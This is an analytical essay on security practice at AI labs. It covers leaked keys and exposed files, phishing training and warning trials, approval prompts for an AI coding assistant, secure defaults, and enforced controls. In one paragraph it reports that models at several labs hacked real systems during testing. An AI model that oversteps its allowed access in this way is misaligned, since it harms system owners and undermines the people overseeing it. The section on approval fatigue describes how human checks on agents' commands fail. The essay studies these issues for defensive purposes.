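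In May 2025 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a working key in a public GitHub repository. The key gave access to at least 60 private or customised models, some apparently built for work at SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian had alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the matter through xAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The repository was gone a few hours later. In July a US government employee published another xAI key.

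Publishing the key was almost certainly a mistake. Leaving it active for eight weeks after a warning would be a shortcut if the employee read the alert and put off acting on it, but they may never have read it. Present bias would explain such a delay at least as well as restraint bias. The company could also have cancelled the key itself if, like GitGuardian, it had been scanning public code for leaked keys. It is not known whether the company had chosen not to scan.

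In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up the software it uses to publish its website. That software made uploaded files public unless someone marked them as private. The exposure appears to have been an easy mistake, since an employee only had to forget a setting. Using software that worked this way was a management choice, though perhaps not a conscious one.

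These exposures were much easier to fix than the problems in the hospitals. Nurses struggled with flat batteries and chewed wristbands every day, whereas cancelling a key or putting a password on a database can take a few minutes. It therefore seems more likely that the people who could have closed the holes had forgotten about them or never knew than that they had used up their compliance budget. Finding the holes is harder, because checking every link, key and file that a large company has ever created is a lot of work, and a lab in a hurry may well skip it.

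### Why the cases cannot rank the companies

More of these cases involve OpenAI than any other company. OpenAI may be much the worst of them at security, but the number of known cases can't establish that, because lapses at different companies may become public at different rates. Suppose one lab has 20 serious lapses in a year and the public hears about half of them, while another has 100 and the public hears about 5%. The first lab will have ten known lapses and the second five, although the second had five times as many.

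The chance that a lapse becomes public probably varies a great deal. OpenAI published a detailed account of the July breach, its employees talk to reporters, and its fame attracts researchers looking for flaws. Wiz found the DeepSeek and Microsoft exposures by searching for open data, and GitGuardian found the xAI key by scanning public code. Both firms sell protection against the kind of problem they found, so they look for what their tools can detect and have reason to publicise it. Neither would find an executive's email about release dates, so the lack of such emails from DeepSeek or xAI is no evidence that their managers never wrote any.

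Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models also hacked real systems during testing. According to the Chinese summary of the Times article, Google's models have done so too, and OpenAI has had the most such incidents, more than ten. Comparing these incidents is a little better than counting newspaper stories, because it concerns one type of event. But the totals still depend on how many tests each company ran, how closely it monitored them, and what it chose to reveal.

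The law did not require OpenAI to disclose the July breach, according to Booth. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said an earlier version would have covered the breach, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it. OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack and called in the police.

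## Can training, warnings and approval prompts keep people careful?

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak monitoring months before the July breach. A good reason to rely on individuals is that they can recognise dangers that no rule covers. Training them is also cheap. If a firm gives 1,000 staff a half-hour security course each year and their time is worth $60 an hour, the course costs $30,000. If a serious breach would cost $10 million, the course only has to cut the yearly chance of one by 0.3 percentage points to pay for itself.

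Employees are also often the first to report an attack. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month study at a large logistics, finance and transport company, which gave about 21,000 employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. In the last five months, their reports would have been enough to identify 252 real phishing campaigns. About 68% of reports were accurate. A second automated filter handled most of the reports, leaving the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study.

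Employees also reported phishing quickly. When the company sent out its own fake phishing emails, about 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign targeted 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, and at least one would very probably do so within five minutes. This is a little optimistic, because if 10% of reports are that quick, the chance of getting at least one is about 57% with eight reports and 93% with 25. But even a report after half an hour could let a company delete the email before most people open it.

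### Does phishing training work?

Phishing is the easiest part of security to run experiments on, because a company can send harmless fake attacks and count who clicks. These experiments can show whether telling people to be careful changes what they do at work. But clicking is usually a mistake rather than a security shortcut, since the person doesn't realise the email is fake, so the experiments can't show whether training would stop an engineer from pasting a key into a chat when she already knows the rule.

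One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health, an American health system. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees, whom the health system had randomly divided into five groups. Employees who clicked on a link saw an ordinary error page if they were in the control group, and a lesson if they were in one of the other four. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or tailored to the email they had clicked on.

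Across the study's ten emails, the trained groups clicked about 12% of the time on average and the control group about 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant but would barely hinder an attacker. If an email of average difficulty goes to 20 people who decide independently whether to click, the chance of at least one click is about 95% for untrained people and 92% for trained people.

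The email's content affected click rates much more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a message about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

The effect was small partly because employees saw a lesson only if they clicked, so in a typical month about nine in ten saw none. When a lesson did appear, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%.

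People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. Those who finished may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the difference, because people who finished a static lesson did no better than those who didn't. But the interactive lessons took more effort and fewer people finished them, so completing one may be a better sign of conscientiousness than completing a static lesson.

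The health system also required everyone to take a general security course every year. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that such courses are worth buying.

Lain and colleagues got a worse result. Their partner company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, and randomly chose half of the employees to see a training page whenever they fell for one. The half assigned to training clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087 clicks) for the other half.

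The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, these employees somewhat resemble the smokers who took on more temptation after flattering feedback about their self-control, though the employees were overconfident about their company's defences rather than their own willpower.

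Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, also found signs that a failed test can backfire. They studied the records of 19,341 university employees who received 17 rounds of fake phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked was sent to a lesson. Employees who clicked in one round clicked in their next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson also raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some designs, including lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect. Because there was no group that clicked but got no lesson, the study can't show whether the lesson caused the increase or merely failed to prevent it.

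### Why the studies disagree

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a trial with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned them to watch lecture videos, to watch the videos and do interactive exercises, or to have no training until after the study. Each then received one fake phishing email. Of the trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained employees, and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 8.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

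The title overstates the evidence. Regulations required the firm to train nearly everyone, so the control group had only 462 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of training is therefore wide, running from about two percentage points fewer clicks to three and a half more. The result is compatible with a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health.

Rozema and Davis also found a hint that training helps against the most convincing emails. The effect of training was nine or ten percentage points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones, partly because trained staff seemed to click on the easy ones more than untrained staff did. But the 462 untrained people were spread over three levels of difficulty, so the difference could easily be noise. An earlier result from the same project shrank in the full study. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster covering about 4,000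 employees, reported that interactive training increased reporting by 37% compared with the control group. In the full study the increase was about 11% and not statistically significant.

The most favourable recent result comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies with the same European owner. Anyone who fell for a fake phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to about 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

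Compulsory training might work where optional training doesn't, since Lain and colleagues tested only the optional kind. But Tóth and colleagues report no untrained group for comparison, and their emails ranged in difficulty from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of recipients. A change in the mix of emails could therefore produce a fall of four percentage points without anyone becoming more careful.

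They also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and treat this as evidence that immediate feedback works. It isn't good evidence, because employees failed about 5% of the tests overall. Someone with five tests left would have a 77% chance of passing them all even if she had learned nothing.

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and other colleagues later found that forcing training on the most susceptible employees did not help, and that falling for phishing had more to do with a lack of attention than a lack of knowledge. According to Ho and colleagues, employees in that study who received training did no better than those who only got an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. This suggests that the useful part of a lesson may be the reminder that phishing exists, in which case it matters little that people close the page after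 ten seconds.

Attention could also explain why training looks better in some studies than in others. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) pooled 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The effect on behaviour itself was 0.36 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. The paper calls this "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour", but an interval that wide is consistent with anything from slight harm to a large benefit. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, a summary by one of the researchers on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, adds that no training method was clearly better than the others.

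Weak study designs probably account for some of the optimism too. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers, most of which report that training works. But most weren't experiments, and samples were often small. The most common design compared the same people before and after training, as Tóth and her colleagues did.

Dawkins and Haney (2026), in *Beyond the Click*, describe the value of phishing simulations as "hotly-debated", but the range of plausible answers is fairly narrow. None of the three randomised trials described here found a large overall benefit, and the largest was 1.7 percentage points. Training is probably worth keeping where it is cheap or the law requires it, but a company would be unwise to count on it.

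### Warnings and habituation

A warning reaches people at the moment of decision, so they don't have to remember a lesson. Lain and colleagues also tested warnings. They randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short warning above each fake phishing email, saying that it looked suspicious, and another third to see a longer one that gave reasons. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for the group with short warnings and 1,289 for the group with long ones. Both kinds of warning cut clicks by about two-thirds, a far larger effect than any of the trials found for training. The difference between short and long warnings was not significant.

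The test conditions favoured warnings, however. The company put these warnings only on its own fake phishing emails, not on other suspicious messages that its filter had let through. An employee saw at most eight of them in 15 months, and every one was correct. A real filter also flags harmless messages. If it flags 100 emails a year for one employee and only two are phishing, she will learn that she can safely ignore 98% of warnings, and may then ignore the other 2% as well.

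Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. Lain and colleagues mention earlier research in which warnings that appeared too often became less effective, but they didn't measure this themselves. To measure it, a researcher would need to show people the same warning after different numbers of earlier ones and see whether they respond less after seeing more.

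An employee who has habituated to warnings has stopped noticing them. This differs from restraint bias because she had no impulse to resist, and from using up a compliance budget because she hasn't decided to skip anything. Habituation and a used-up compliance budget are hard to separate in practice, because a frequent warning is both easy to stop noticing and tiresome.

Repetition doesn't always wear people down. Employees in the study by Lain and colleagues kept reporting suspicious emails for over a year. At UC San Diego Health, employees completed 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of later ones. But these events were weeks apart and reporting was voluntary, whereas someone working with an AI coding assistant may have to answer dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

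### Approving a coding assistant's commands

Claude Code is an AI system from Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands or changing files. These prompts are meant to prevent harmful actions, such as deleting the wrong data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them and warns of approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

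Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. An attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe and useful, so neither figure shows that anyone was careless. The assistant may also have started proposing fewer bad commands, so the rise doesn't show that users became less careful.

Users were much more critical of the assistant's plans for whole tasks, and rejected 39% of them. They may often have wanted the work done differently, without thinking about security. But the rejections suggest that the same people who approve single commands without checking them will read and refuse a proposal when it contains enough information for them to form an opinion.

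Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the assistant run some commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. Like the hospital staff who put cups over sensors, these users had probably decided that the control wasn't worth the interruption.

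Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers coded in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

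Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation, and it is a more direct measurement than anything in the phishing trials.

The fall has other possible causes. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more of the testers who never read them. Tiredness and a wish to finish could also lower the rate without any habituation to the prompts. Comparing testers who had worked equally long but seen different numbers of prompts would help separate these effects. Anthropic does not report such a comparison.

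The overall rate may also understate how often people catch dangerous commands in ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and some may have thought, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic published these figures when it announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default, so it had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

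The early rate is arguably more worrying than the late one, because habituation within a session can't easily explain why 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command near the beginning. They may have brought the habit from other software, or may not have thought that checking was their job. Nobody asked the testers beforehand whether they would notice such a command, so the test doesn't show whether they were overconfident.

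### Which decisions deserve a person's attention

In the trial by Rozema and Davis, people clicked on phishing emails roughly 10% of the time and reported them about as often. If an attacker emails 100 such people and they act independently, the chance that nobody clicks is about one in 38,000, and so is the chance that nobody reports the email. The company will therefore almost certainly get at least one click, because avoiding that would require all 100 people to be careful. It will also almost certainly get at least one report, which is enough to raise the alarm.

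That makes reporting a good use of human attention, although the report may still come too late. Rozema and Davis could compare the timing for 17 of their fake emails. For nine of them, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. Reporting works best if the company can act on it within minutes and the first click isn't disastrous by itself.

Approval prompts leave less room for error, because usually only one person sees each one. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day for 200 days a year, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see 20,000 prompts, 20 of them dangerous, and at five seconds each they will take her about 28 hours. At the rate in Anthropic's test, she will stop about three of the dangerous ones. That is more than nine hours of checking for each one she stops, so it would be understandable if she started clicking faster.

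Now suppose she sees only the 200 most suspicious requests, one a day, and that these include 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. Spending a full minute on each would take her less than three and a half hours in total. If she catches 60% of those 15, she will stop nine. The 60% is a guess, but not an absurd one for someone who has time to read and finds a real problem about once every three weeks. She will miss the five she isn't shown, so the gain depends on how well the company chooses what to show her.

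Human attention is therefore best suited to decisions that are rare, that fairly often deserve a "no", and that come with enough information to judge them. Examples include reviewing a plan for a large change and deciding whether a new colleague should have access to the model weights. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reading every command or checking every link in every email is a poor use of attention because the answer is nearly always the same.

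The form that the engineer avoided at 11:30 at night has this problem too. If the colleague who signs it approves 40 requests a week and refuses one a year, his signature probably adds little but delay. He might do more good if the company granted routine requests automatically, for an hour at a time, and sent him only the two or three a month that looked odd.

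## How much does a secure default setting change?

If access keys expire by default, the engineer gets the safer key by doing nothing. She doesn't have to read a warning or predict in the spring how she will behave at 11:30 at night.

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff offers multi-factor authentication, and only one person in ten changes the default setting. If it is off by default, 100 people turn it on, so it protects 10% of the staff. If it is on by default, 100 people turn it off, so it protects 90%. Turning it on by default therefore protects 800 more people, even though no one has become more careful.

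The result depends heavily on the made-up figure of one in ten. If half the staff changed whatever setting they found, half would be protected whether the default was on or off. If everyone had a firm opinion about multi-factor authentication, the default would hardly matter.

### Why people keep the setting they find

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on an earlier theory that gives three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping the default saves the effort of finding the menu and weighing the options. People also read a default as a recommendation, so a new employee who sees that folders start out private will probably infer that the company wants them private. Finally, people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and someone who would never bother to sign up for multi-factor authentication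 may still hesitate to remove it.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the theory on the studies they had collected. Two trained coders rated how far each reason applied in each study. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments do vary this. In Chile, people could once opt out of organ donation just by ticking a box, but later they needed a notarised statement.

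Effort probably matters. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* pooled 184 results on interventions that make a choice easier or harder. Interventions that changed the effort involved had an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for all interventions.

### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets comparing people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. The datasets covered 73,675 people, and the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points. That is a lot for such an easy change, but only about a third of the 80 points in the example above.

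The effect also varied widely. Defaults worked as intended in 46 of the datasets, made no significant difference in ten and had the opposite effect in two. They had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people care less about which product they get than about the environment. The analysis had no separate category for security.

Time pressure may explain some of the variation. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues ran four experiments and found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the default option had a trivial advantage or none. If this holds at work, secure defaults would help most when people are rushed, which is also when they seem most likely to take shortcuts. This is an inference, because a short time limit in an experiment differs from a deadline at a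 company.

Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work in general. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, and defaults are one type. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, along with moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues thought the bias was severe, and when they corrected for it, the average fell to 0.04 (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022).

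Maier and colleagues calculated that the data were about equally likely whether or not nudges had an average effect, so their paper does not show that nudges don't work, despite its title. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, they lowered the estimated effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one. For a choice that is close to evenly split, an effect of 0.23 would raise the share of people picking the nudged option from about 44% to 56%.

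*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) was similarly sceptical but named defaults as an exception. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that both critiques emphasised an average near zero even though their own models implied that effects vary widely. The models also assumed that effects are spread symmetrically around the average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, this assumption implied that many negative results had gone unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little and a few do a lot.

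The average effect of 0.68 for defaults is probably too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. For a company, the average matters less than whether its own staff would want a different setting. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that nudges work better when people already want the option. That is encouraging for efforts to reduce security shortcuts, because the people who take them agree with the rule.

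### What happened when Google and Microsoft changed the default

In 2021 Google began turning on multi-factor authentication for its users automatically. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that the company had enrolled over 150 million people this way and had required multi-factor authentication for more than two million YouTube creators. Compromised accounts among these users fell by 50%. The creators were little more than 1% of the group, so the result mostly reflects automatic enrolment.

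Google's basis for comparison is unclear. Kim describes a decrease among the enrolled users, while 9to5Google reports a comparison with people who weren't enrolled. Google did not describe a randomised trial, so enrolled and unenrolled users may have differed in other ways. Halving compromises among 150 million people would still be a very large benefit.

Microsoft has published more about how many people keep the setting. Weinert (2020) admitted in *Introducing security defaults* that only about 9% of users in organisations ever encountered multi-factor authentication, despite years of "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops". In October 2019 Microsoft began turning on security defaults for new customers. This package required everyone in the organisation to register for multi-factor authentication. By January 2020 more than 60,000 new organisations had the package, and only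 a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use more advanced controls. Microsoft later reported, on an undated page, that 94% of 20 million customers on free plans keep it.

The 9% counts users and the 94% counts organisations, although the figures closely resemble the hypothetical 10% and 90%. Only administrators can switch the package off, so it is a default for them but a requirement for everyone else. The 94% shows that administrators rarely change the setting, but it doesn't measure how many employees would have kept it given the choice.

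Administrators may keep the package because they have no strong view about it. Weinert writes that most small businesses just want their email and document sharing to work, and won't touch the security settings until they get hacked.

Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reports that organisations with security defaults had 80% fewer compromises than Microsoft's customers overall. But most of these organisations were fairly new and might have had fewer old accounts and leaked passwords anyway. A comparison of organisations that joined just before and just after October 2019 would be more convincing, but Weinert doesn't report one.

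He also says that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lack multi-factor authentication. As with the list of breached companies, this figure means little unless we know what share of all accounts lack multi-factor authentication. If only 9% of users have it, accounts with it are about 99% less likely to be hacked than accounts without it.

That is much better than the 50% or 80% that followed automatic enrolment. Part of the gap may be because people who chose the extra protection were also more careful in other ways. A default also covers people who aren't careful, so the 50% and 80% figures are probably a better guide to what a company would gain by changing its default.

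### What happened when GitHub and Snowflake required it

GitHub used a requirement rather than a default. From March 2023, it told groups of developers that they had to turn on multi-factor authentication to keep contributing code. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of those who received the requirement that year complied. Use rose by 54% among all active contributors, including those the requirement did not yet cover. This is a relative increase, so if 20% had used it before, about 31% would afterwards.

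Even with the requirement, requests to GitHub's support staff for help with multi-factor authentication fell by a third. The company credits research and design work before the launch. For example, it asked people to check their setup after 28 days, and 25% of users fixed a mistake or replaced a lost login method before they were locked out. This fits the idea of a compliance budget, because the company made the step less burdensome as well as compulsory. GitHub did not report whether fewer accounts were hacked.

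Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, made multi-factor authentication a default before making it a requirement. In spring 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to take data from its customers' accounts. The accounts had no multi-factor authentication, and some of the passwords dated back to November 2020, according to Cybersecurity Dive. About 165 customers were potentially exposed.

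Snowflake announced that in October 2024 it made multi-factor authentication the default for people using passwords in newly created accounts. It only advised existing customers to adopt it. The new default would not have protected the customers who had just lost data, because their accounts already existed.

Snowflake then planned to block all password-only logins by November 2025, but it took longer. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out a later timetable:

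| Period | Who has to stop using a password alone |
|---|---|
| September 2025 to January 2026 | People logging in through Snowflake's own web interface |
| May to July 2026 | All new users, including those who connect through other software |
| August to October 2026 | All existing users, and automated programs |

The last stage was originally due to end in August 2026, but Snowflake extended it after customers complained about the complexity. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes how customers can request more time. Trial accounts are exempt. Even if every customer meets the October deadline, Snowflake will have taken about two and a half years from the first known theft to close the gap.

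Some of the delay was reasonable. Automated programs can't answer a prompt on a phone, and switching off their passwords can break reports and data transfers that a business relies on. Keboola, whose product runs on Snowflake, warned customers in its notice *Action Required* that older setups would stop working from September 2026. Snowflake could change the default for new accounts in a few months because they have no such connections to break.

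Microsoft has also moved towards requirements. Microsoft says that by November 2025 multi-factor authentication was mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud computing service. The company is still changing defaults too. In *Goodbye SMS or phone calls*, Hale (2026) reports that passkeys will become the default way for businesses to log in. A passkey lets someone log in the way they unlock their phone or laptop, such as with a fingerprint, so it may save effort as well as improve security.

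### Default settings for an AI lab

An AI lab could apply the same idea whenever someone creates something new:

| New item | Secure default | A good reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage folder | Private | The lab wants to publish the data |
| Credential | Expires within hours and opens one system | A job runs for several weeks |
| Project | Visible only to its team | Other teams build on the code |
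| Test environment | No internet access | The test involves browsing the web |

Private storage is the easiest of these defaults to justify, because most folders never need to be public. It also makes forgetting to change the setting less dangerous. If Anthropic's website software had kept files private by default, a forgetful employee would have left an announcement unpublished, and a colleague would soon have asked where it was. Nobody inside the company has the same reason to notice a file that is public by mistake.

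For credentials, the benefit grows over time. Suppose a lab issues 2,000 keys a year, 1% of them leak, and nobody notices. If the keys never expire, outsiders could use 100 leaked keys after five years. If they expire after a day unless the developer asks for a permanent one, and one developer in ten does, outsiders could use about ten. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the permanent keys. If those expired after a month, there would usually be no working leaked keys. Snowflake uses a secure default of this kind for the access tokens it introduced in 2025 to replace passwords in other software, which have an expiry date and a limited role unless someone changes this, according to Snowflake (2025).

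Making new projects visible only to their team would protect research insights, which a lab can't lock away as easily as model weights. The team can still invite anyone who needs the code. But people have a reason to add a colleague who is waiting for access and little reason to remove one who has moved on, so a project that started with eight readers might have 200 after a few years. The protection would last longer if guests' access ended after, say, three months unless someone renewed it.

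Teams are most likely to override a secure default in test environments, because many tests need software from the internet. If eight teams in ten have to open a connection, the default protects only the other two, and opening one becomes routine. A lab could keep an internal copy of common software so that most teams don't need to change the setting. This would take staff time, and it wouldn't stop a team that still wanted a connection. OpenAI deliberately gave its models access to a download service in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so blocking connections by default might not have prevented the breach. But someone would have had to open the connection, and OpenAI could have asked that person to record why.

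Test environments also need an end date, because the people who created one may have left before anyone checks whether it is still needed. After hackers got in through an old test account, Microsoft built a system that creates test environments with secure defaults and an enforced time limit, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024).

### Where defaults fall short

People opt out of a default when it keeps interrupting them. Claude Code's approval prompts were on by default, but users had switched them all off in a quarter of interactive sessions. Only 6% of Microsoft's free customers turned off security defaults. The two figures measure different things, but it makes sense that people would tolerate an occasional login check more readily than dozens of approval prompts in an afternoon.

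Restraint bias could make this worse. If expiring keys had been the default, the engineer who turned one down might have accepted it out of inertia. But someone confident enough might still ask for a permanent key, so the people who opted out would include those who most needed the protection.

Existing systems usually keep their old settings when a default changes. Microsoft's 2019 default did not apply to organisations that had joined earlier. The company began extending it to them only in mid-2022, and expected this to protect another 60 million accounts. Suppose a lab has 1,000 storage folders, adds 20% each year and never deletes any. If it makes new folders private by default today, the change will cover 17% of its folders after one year and 42% after three. To increase coverage faster, the lab has to change the old folders or delete them. After the test-account breach, Microsoft removed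 more than 1.7 million unused or outdated systems, according to Microsoft (2024), and by September 2024 it had eliminated 5.75 million inactive customer environments.

An insecure default spreads the same way a secure one does. If a lab's template for new projects gives everyone access, people will keep that setting because changing it takes effort and because they assume that whoever wrote the template had thought about it. One person's careless choice can then expose hundreds of projects. A lab should therefore review a template much more carefully than any single project that uses it.

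Even a very successful default leaves gaps that an attacker can use. Suppose criminals obtain the passwords of 20 random employees at the company with 1,000 staff. If multi-factor authentication covers 10% of the staff, the criminals will almost certainly find an account without it. If it covers 90%, their chance of finding one is still 88%. To bring that chance below 10%, the company would have to cover about 99.5% of its staff, so no more than five people could opt out.

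## When should a security rule be enforced, and how is it kept from being bypassed?

To leave so few gaps, the company would have to stop letting people opt out of multi-factor authentication. It would then be an enforced control, which the engineer can't switch off alone, however tired or confident she is. But an enforced control also stops people who have a good reason to bypass it. A chat program that blocks access keys from being sent will block them even when customers are locked out and sending a key is the quickest way to help.

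### A test for enforcement

Enforcement is most likely to be worth the trouble when a lapse could do severe or irreversible harm, people are often tempted to lapse, and few of them have a legitimate reason for an exception. On any occasion when someone could break a rule, enforcing it pays if

p × q × H > c + e × d

Here p is the chance that she would break the rule without a good reason, q is the chance that this leads to harm, and H is the size of the harm. The time she loses to the control is c. The chance that she has a good reason for an exception is e, and the harm from delaying her in that case is d.

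Suppose a lab is deciding whether to restrict copying of its model weights. Without a restriction, people would put a copy somewhere they shouldn't on 5% of occasions. One in 10,000 of those copies would lead to a theft costing $1 billion, so the expected harm is $5,000 per occasion. The restriction would take half an hour of an engineer's time ($50), and one request in 50 would be so urgent that the delay would cost $5,000, for an average cost of $150. Because this is less than the expected harm, the lab should enforce the restriction.

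For sharing an ordinary document outside the team, however, the same calculation shows that a private default is better than an enforced rule. If people share carelessly 10% of the time, with the same one in 10,000 chance of a $100,000 loss, the expected harm is $1 per share, while five minutes spent getting approval costs about $8.

If restraint bias operates here, it would distort the lab's estimate of p. Calm engineers might say they would misplace a copy of the weights 0.5% of the time when the true figure is 5%. The lab would then estimate the expected harm at $500 instead of $5,000, but it would still make the right decision because $500 is well above $150. If a theft would cost only $100 million, the lab would estimate the expected harm at $50 when it was really $500, and would wrongly leave the rule optional. It's safer to estimate p from records of what people have done than from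 what they expect to do.

The formula also treats every harm as a sum of money, which is doubtful when the harm is irreversible. A company can cancel a leaked key as soon as it notices, so a good default and a weekly search may be enough. But it can't retrieve copied model weights, which is a reason to enforce a rule that protects them even when the estimated costs and benefits of enforcement are close.

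A company can often reduce the number of legitimate exceptions before enforcing a rule. For example, a strict block on internet access in test environments becomes practical once an internal copy of common software meets most teams' needs.

### How the main controls work

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access needed for its current task. Someone who tests a model's answers may need to send it questions but not to copy its weights. Tasks change, and people rarely ask to lose access they no longer use. Access that expires automatically solves this problem because people must renew it to keep it.

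A hardware login key is a device that users plug in or tap to prove who they are. When a user registers it with a website, the device creates a secret tied to that site's address. At each login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it in a way that depends on the address. A fake site has a different address, so it can't get a signature that the real site will accept. Codes sent to a phone lack this protection, because a user fooled by a fake site will type in the code, and whoever runs the fake site can immediately use it on the real one.

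The device therefore protects people who have already fallen for a phishing email, which training and warnings can't do. Google began requiring hardware keys for its staff in early 2017. The following year it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. Google was reporting on itself, had no comparison group, and couldn't count thefts it hadn't noticed. But about one person in ten clicked in some of the phishing trials, so no known thefts among 85,000 people is impressive. The keys don't help if malicious software takes over a laptop after its owner has logged in.

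An enforced control can also save staff effort instead of using up their compliance budget. In a 2016 paper, Google engineers reported that staff spent nearly two-thirds less time logging in with hardware keys than with one-time codes.

A ban on publishing working keys is a good candidate for enforcement, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to publish one. GitHub's Push Protection feature blocks credentials by scanning text for patterns, such as the characters at the start of a particular company's keys, so it misses passwords without a recognisable pattern. Organisations can require a second person's approval before anyone overrides a block, which turns a reminder into an enforced control. Most requests for an exception will be false alarms, such as a made-up key in a tutorial.

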